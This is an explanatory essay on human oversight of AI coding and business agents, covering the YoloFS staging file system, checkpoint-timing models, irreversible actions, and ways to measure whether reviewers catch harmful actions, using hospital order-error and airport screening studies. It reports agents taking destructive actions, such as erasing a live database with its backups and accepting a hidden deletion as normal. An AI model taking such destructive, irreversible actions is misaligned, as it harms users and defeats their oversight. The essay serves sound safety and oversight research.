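A user who sees a command in full may still not know what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file problems. In one example, an agent asks to build a program, and the prompt shows a routine build command. Even a careful reader could not tell from that prompt that a malicious component inside the project would read the user's login key and change their command-line settings.

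Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss or exposure, 29 percent took considerable effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to reverse. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so permanent damage is probably a smaller share of agents' mistakes overall. Still, 42 percent of the cases involved files outside the project, where a programmer's usual version history doesn't help.

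YoloFS is a file system that stages effects instead of commands. The agent's command runs, but every change goes to a separate holding area and the original files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files it created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier state. The agent can't approve its own changes; at the end, the user reviews the combined changes and keeps or discards them.

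Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops a command when it tries to open a protected file and asks the user about that file. In the build example, the user would see a request to read the login key, which is much easier to judge than the build command.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks and accepted the changes as normal in 3. In one of those 3, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion to be part of the job.

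In those three tasks the original files were safe until the final review, but the test included no human reviewers, so we don't know whether a person would have noticed. The projects were tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file would stand out. After a long session with hundreds of changed files, the user would have the same problem as an attending physician with a full inbox of orders to co-sign.

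Staging did not hinder routine work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, and it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 by running commands in a restricted environment, so staging isn't the only way to reduce prompts.

YoloFS covers only files, but many databases allow something similar. The software could delete old customer records from a copy of the database, then show the user that this removed 40,000 records, including 300 for customers who ordered last month. The user could recognise that mistake without understanding the command. Hospitals have no real equivalent, because they can't see how a dose affects a patient without giving it.

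### How often to check a long task

If an agent's task has many steps, the user can check each one, check only at the end, or do something in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. For each possible next checkpoint, it calculates

expected time = time to check + (chance that every step is right × time for the rest of the task) + (chance of an error × time to find it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish)

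The last part is an average over every step where the first error could occur. The model works backwards from the end of the task, so the best plan for the later steps is already computed when it selects an earlier checkpoint.

How often the user should check depends on how errors build up. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole task has only a 35 percent chance. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a check after step 5, it has to redo four. Checks also take time, so more reliable agents need fewer of them.

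Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants who supervised a simulated agent through shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with the model's checkpoints, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The checkpoints shortened the task by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Eighty-one percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

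Every task in this comparison contained an error. Each participant also did one error-free task, so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time. Intermediate checks only add time when there is no error, so in real use they would save less time on average, and with a very reliable agent they could save none.

The model also assumes that a user who checks will always recognise an error. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model counts only time, so it gives sending a confidential file to a stranger the same weight as any other step the agent can redo in ten seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. The model is best suited to the reversible steps between those checkpoints.

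### Actions that nobody can fully undo

An undo usually restores the thing the agent changed, but not everything that followed from the change.

| Action | What someone can restore or stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change a file | The earlier version | Work that others based on the wrong version |
| Delete records that have a separate backup | The records as of the last backup | The outage and any later changes |
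| Delete records and their backups | Often nothing | The loss |
| Pay the wrong supplier | The money, if the supplier or bank cooperates | Fees and delay |
| Send a confidential email | Little once someone has read it | The disclosure |
| Expose a password | Future access, once the owner replaces it | Anything an intruder has already copied |
| Give a drug | Later doses | The effects of the first dose |

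The same command can belong in different rows depending on where it runs. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a contract may look identical in a prompt, so the software has to check that a copy exists before treating a deletion as reversible.

The agent must also be unable to delete whatever is needed to undo its actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that Git, the usual version history for code, stores its records in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. At PocketOS, the call that erased the live database also erased the backups, so a rule allowing deletions when backups existed would have allowed that one.

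Finally, the undo has to remain available until someone notices the error. In the reports of damaged files where it was known whether and when users noticed, 83 percent noticed immediately, 10 percent noticed later, and 8 percent remained unaware. A missing customer record could easily go unnoticed for longer, because it causes no trouble until that customer calls.

The agent could hide the old customer records from everyday use instead of deleting them, without any approval beyond the user's chosen cut-off. If nobody asks for them within, say, three months, the software could request approval to delete them permanently and list any that staff had restored. If the law requires the company to erase the data sooner, someone should instead check the exact list of records before the deletion command runs.

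## How can you tell whether a checkpoint reviews or only signs?

Approval and override rates can't show whether a checkpoint reviews or only signs, because they don't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer stopped. Two reviewers who each refuse 30 of 1,000 actions both have a 97 percent approval rate, even if one stops nearly all the harmful actions and the other stops none.

To tell these reviewers apart, a team needs some actions for which it knows the right decision. It can look for approvals that people later reversed, plant mistakes, or ask an expert to recheck a sample of approvals.

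### Orders withdrawn and placed again

The wrong-patient figures in the trials of photographs and retyping came from a measure called retract-and-reorder. Software counts the orders that a clinician withdraws within 10 minutes of placing them and then places for another patient within the next 10 minutes.

Adelman and colleagues tested the measure by interviewing clinicians soon after the software flagged an event. Of 223 events, 170 were wrong-patient orders (76.2 percent, plausible range 71 to 82). They then estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, that is 58 per 100,000 orders, and one clinician in six placed at least one. Based on voluntary reports, an average hospital would have had about nine a year.

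The interviews also showed what caused the errors. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that interruptions explained 80.6 percent of them. Only 10.6 percent came from clicking on a neighbouring name in the patient list, which many people had assumed was the cause.

The measure finds only mistakes that the clinician notices quickly and corrects personally. *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* (Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues, 2023) also looked for mistakes that the measure misses. Among 293,039 orders for scans involving radiation, it found 148 wrong-patient orders that clinicians had withdrawn in time and 3 that had reached a patient, or about one in 50 of the errors found. The 3 came from a state reporting system, so a scan that nobody recognised as a mistake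 would appear in neither count.

This makes a fall in the count hard to interpret. Clinicians may be making fewer mistakes, or they may have stopped rereading their orders after signing. A clinician whose manager tracks the count could also lower it by waiting 11 minutes before placing the corrected order, or by asking a colleague to place it.

Spector and colleagues extend the method to other errors, such as a wrong dose or frequency, by looking for orders that a clinician withdraws and then places again for the same patient with one detail changed. In a preliminary test of the frequency measure, 130 of 151 flagged events (86 percent) were real errors when the measure counted orders withdrawn within 30 minutes. Shortening the limit to 5 minutes raised the share of real errors only to 88 percent and lost more than half of the events. The best time limit therefore depends on the type of mistake,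 and a team has to interview people to find it.

### Orders cancelled as mistaken

Some order entry systems let clinicians void an order, which means cancelling it and marking it as a mistake. *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) examined 5.8 million drug orders from a Chicago teaching hospital. Clinicians had voided 28,695 of them (0.5 percent), and earlier studies suggest that about 70 percent of voided orders are real errors.

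Staff voided 4 percent of the orders that students entered, 1 percent of those from nurses and 0.4 percent of those from physicians. A physician also had to approve the students' orders, so more people had a chance to notice a mistake. Students may well make more mistakes too, so a high rate of voided orders can be a sign of poor ordering or of good review.

A count of voided orders can include errors caught by someone other than the person who placed the order, which retract-and-reorder leaves out. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) covers one study in which pharmacists had voided nearly half of the mistaken orders. The reasons clinicians select for voiding an order are less useful. In another study, when clinicians selected "wrong patient", it was the true reason only about half the time. Clinicians can also hide a mistake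 by cancelling the order in the ordinary way, and they have a motive to do so if voided orders count against them.

### Actions undone and redone by an agent's user

A team could search an agent's log for the same pattern, in which someone reverses an action and then repeats it on a different target. For example, a user approves archiving one customer's records, restores them six minutes later, and has the agent archive another customer's instead. If the user approved the original action at a prompt, the event is direct evidence that the user missed a mistake when approving it.

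The team should count only reversals that a person made or asked for, because agents often retry their own commands and those retries would outnumber the human reversals. A user may not look at the result until the next morning, so a 10-minute window could be far too short. The team can start with a one-day window, ask users about a few dozen reversals soon after they happen, and shorten the window if most of the later reversals turn out to be changes of mind.

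Counting reversals misses mistakes that nobody can reverse, including some of the worst. If an agent deletes a database and its backups, the log will contain no reversal.

### Dangerous orders for patients who don't exist

A seeded error is a mistake that someone places deliberately and safely to measure how often a checkpoint catches such mistakes. The Leapfrog Group, which grades American hospitals on safety, runs the largest programme of this kind in hospitals. Its test covers the alerts in order-entry software, and nearly 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

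*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients, with ages, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, into its live record system. Prescribers then enter a set of dangerous orders for these patients and note any warnings. The score is the share of those orders that triggered a correct alert. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the designers took the orders from real cases in which patients had suffered serious harm or died.

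To meet the standard described in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must have software that warns about at least 60 percent of the test errors and prescribers who enter at least 85 percent of inpatient drug orders electronically. The share of hospitals that met this standard rose from 66 percent in 2018 to 90 percent in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*. Recent scores average about 75 percent, so the software still misses about a quarter of the test errors on average.

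The improvement is probably real, but hospitals choose whether to take part. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reports that a court ordered Leapfrog to remove hospitals that had declined to take part from its grades. Some of those hospitals may have weak software.

Hospitals also run the test themselves and report their own results. Leapfrog gives each one a slightly different set of orders to make cheating harder. A hospital could still raise its score by switching on every available alert, including those that clinicians routinely override, because the score measures whether a warning appeared, not whether anyone acted on it. In *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?*, Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, told Becker's Hospital Review only that she hoped the systems were also catching errors for real patients.

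Co and colleagues used the test to compare a commercial drug database with the hospitals that had installed it. With every alert switched on, the database scored 94 percent. Hospitals using the same product averaged 65.7 percent in 2018, with scores from 24.2 to 100. The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation, so much of it probably came from each hospital's own settings. A company that installs an agent with an automated reviewer should test its own installation, because a published catch rate won't reflect the exceptions the company's users have added.

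### Planted errors in a reviewer's queue

The same method can test people. *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance* (Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch programme that emails two test patients to hospital pharmacies every three months. Each patient has a medical history, laboratory results and a medication list with planted prescribing errors. Pharmacists have a month to report what they find, and later get feedback. About 55 percent of Dutch hospital pharmacies take part.

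In an earlier study of 57 Dutch hospital pharmacies, staff detected 59 percent of the planted errors. The other 41 percent got past them, a share that can't be calculated from Houston's voluntary reports. The detection rate may be different in everyday work. The pharmacists knew the patients were invented, so they may have looked harder, and they couldn't ask the ward about anything odd.

Airports plant errors during live screening. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without the added image.

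In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The scores helped predict which screeners would catch people carrying real prohibited items in covert tests. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure vigilance, at least where they resemble the real danger.

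Fake threats planted in X-ray images to test baggage screeners don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34 percent of the planted images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot bad fakes will get high scores without getting better at finding weapons. Similarly, an agent's user could learn that planted commands always mention a server the company doesn't own.

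Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. This benefits an airport that plants fakes permanently. But if a team plants errors for two weeks and then stops, the catch rate it measured may be higher than the real rate in the months that follow.

### How many planted errors are enough?

A catch rate from a small sample can be far from the true one. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the usual approximation for the 95 percent range is

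p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, plus or minus about 2 points. A team whose reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors gets a much less precise estimate.

| Caught | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 28–72% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 45–55% |
| 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | 11.5–15.7% |

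A team needs four times as many planted errors to halve the margin of error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 50 percent, it would need to plant nearly 400 errors in each period it compares.

The approximation fails when the catch rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, it gives a margin of error of zero. The exact method, which Spector and colleagues use for their own measures, gives a range of 83 to 100 percent for the true catch rate. The formula also treats every planted error as independent. If two people answer most of a team's prompts, the result mainly describes those two.

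Scoring individuals takes more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images weren't too easy. This means that 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. With *k* times as many tests, a reliability of *r* becomes

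k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reaching 0.9 would take about 390 images per screener by this formula, which fitted the airport's data. Few agent users would see that many planted commands, so a team should use the results to judge the checkpoint rather than to rank its staff.

### What the log and an expert can add

A team can compute several other measures without planting anything.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it misses | How someone could game it |
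|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Seconds from seeing the action to deciding | Whether the person was reading or had left the desk | Leave the prompt open before approving |
| Edit rate | Share of approved actions that the reviewer changed first | Errors that remain after the edit | Change a word |
| Refusals by severity | Refusal rate for serious actions, compared with routine ones | Which of the serious actions were actually wrong | Refuse anything marked "high risk" |
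| Expert audit | Share of sampled approvals that an expert judges harmful | Rare errors, and errors the expert also misses | Choose an easy sample or a lenient expert |

Review time is most useful for catching approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the proposal. A user who approves a 200-word plan in two seconds can't have read it. A longer time doesn't show whether the user reviewed the plan carefully, and even a short time can be reasonable for familiar work. Hospital pharmacists, for example, spent an average of 8 seconds on simple drug orders.

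The edit rate is weaker evidence of review. For each faulty draft in the patient-message simulation, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left its error in place. The rate would be more meaningful if it counted only edits that change the action's target, amount or effect, but it still wouldn't measure the share of errors caught.

Comparing refusal rates by severity can show whether reviewers distinguish between actions at all. If they refuse 3 percent of log-file deletions and 3 percent of customer-record deletions, they probably aren't weighing the risk. Someone who doesn't know the reviewers' decisions should grade the severity, because an action may seem more dangerous to a grader who knows it was refused.

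An expert audit of ordinary work can estimate the catch rate. Suppose reviewers refuse 200 of 10,000 actions, and an expert judges that 30 of the refused actions were harmful. The expert then reads a random sample of 500 of the 9,800 approved actions and finds 2 more harmful ones. At that rate, about 39 of all the approved actions were harmful, so the reviewers caught an estimated 30 of 69, or 43 percent. Because this estimate relies on only 2 harmful approvals, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 140, and the catch rate anywhere from 18 to 86 percent.

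The team can find more errors for the same effort by reading more of the riskiest actions. King and colleagues trained a model to predict which drug orders clinicians would void. At one setting, clinicians had voided a tenth of the orders it flagged, and these made up about a fifth of all voided orders. This implies that the model flagged about 1 percent of orders. An audit of flagged actions should supplement a random sample, because the model may miss new kinds of mistakes.

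The expert can miss errors too. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. They judged 0.24 percent improper in one group of about 39,800 prescriptions and 1 percent in a second group of similar size, where pharmacists worked under a different system. The second group may have contained more errors, or its pharmacists may have searched more thoroughly. A team can check its auditor by adding a few known errors to the sample.

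### The cost and ethics of planting errors in live work

A planted error must never be able to take effect. *Price Checks, Test Scripts Can Cause Errors* (Pharmacy Times, 2019) reports that some hospitals and doctors' offices send pharmacies test prescriptions to find out what a drug will cost the patient. Pharmacies may dispense these by mistake, so a label reading "test" is poor protection. Anthropic's experiment avoided the problem by changing only the text on the screen.

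Reviewing planted errors takes little time. At 16 seconds a prompt, the typical time in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a team would spend about 27 minutes on 100 of them. Writing convincing examples takes longer, and so does the investigation if a user believes that the agent really tried to delete the customer database. The software should reveal a planted error as soon as the user decides, then show the real action for a fresh decision.

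A more serious objection is that planting errors deceives users. The airport's screeners knew that the system was testing them, though not which bags contained a planted image. A team can likewise tell users that it plants errors, how often, and who sees the results. Telling them may make them more careful than usual, but testing them secretly could make them distrust the team.

Users might also dismiss a real danger as another test. The team should therefore treat every refusal as genuine unless the software identifies it as a response to a test, and should plant no tests during an outage or other emergency. Punishing people for low scores would add to the problem. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results, which gives screeners a reason to concentrate on recognising fakes.

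### A measurement plan for a team running an agent

Suppose a team's users answer about 10,000 permission prompts a month.

1. Before collecting data, write down what counts as a harmful action and choose the lowest acceptable catch rate for each level of severity.
2. For every prompt, log what the user saw, how long they took, what they decided, and whether anyone later reversed the action.
3. Plant about 100 harmful actions a month, spread across users and times of day. Base some on past incidents, and include quiet mistakes, such as a deletion with the wrong cut-off date.
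4. Have an expert read 200 random approvals a month, plus every approved action that nobody can undo. Mix in some refused actions and known errors, and hide the original decisions.
5. Search the log each week for approved actions that someone undid and redid on another target, and ask those users what happened while they still remember.
6. Report the catch rate with its plausible range, next to the share of acceptable actions that users refused. Use review times and edits only to decide where to look more closely.

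One month is enough to identify a very weak checkpoint. If users catch 20 of the first 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 12 and 28 percent. A team that set its minimum at 50 percent should change the checkpoint then, without waiting for a more precise figure.
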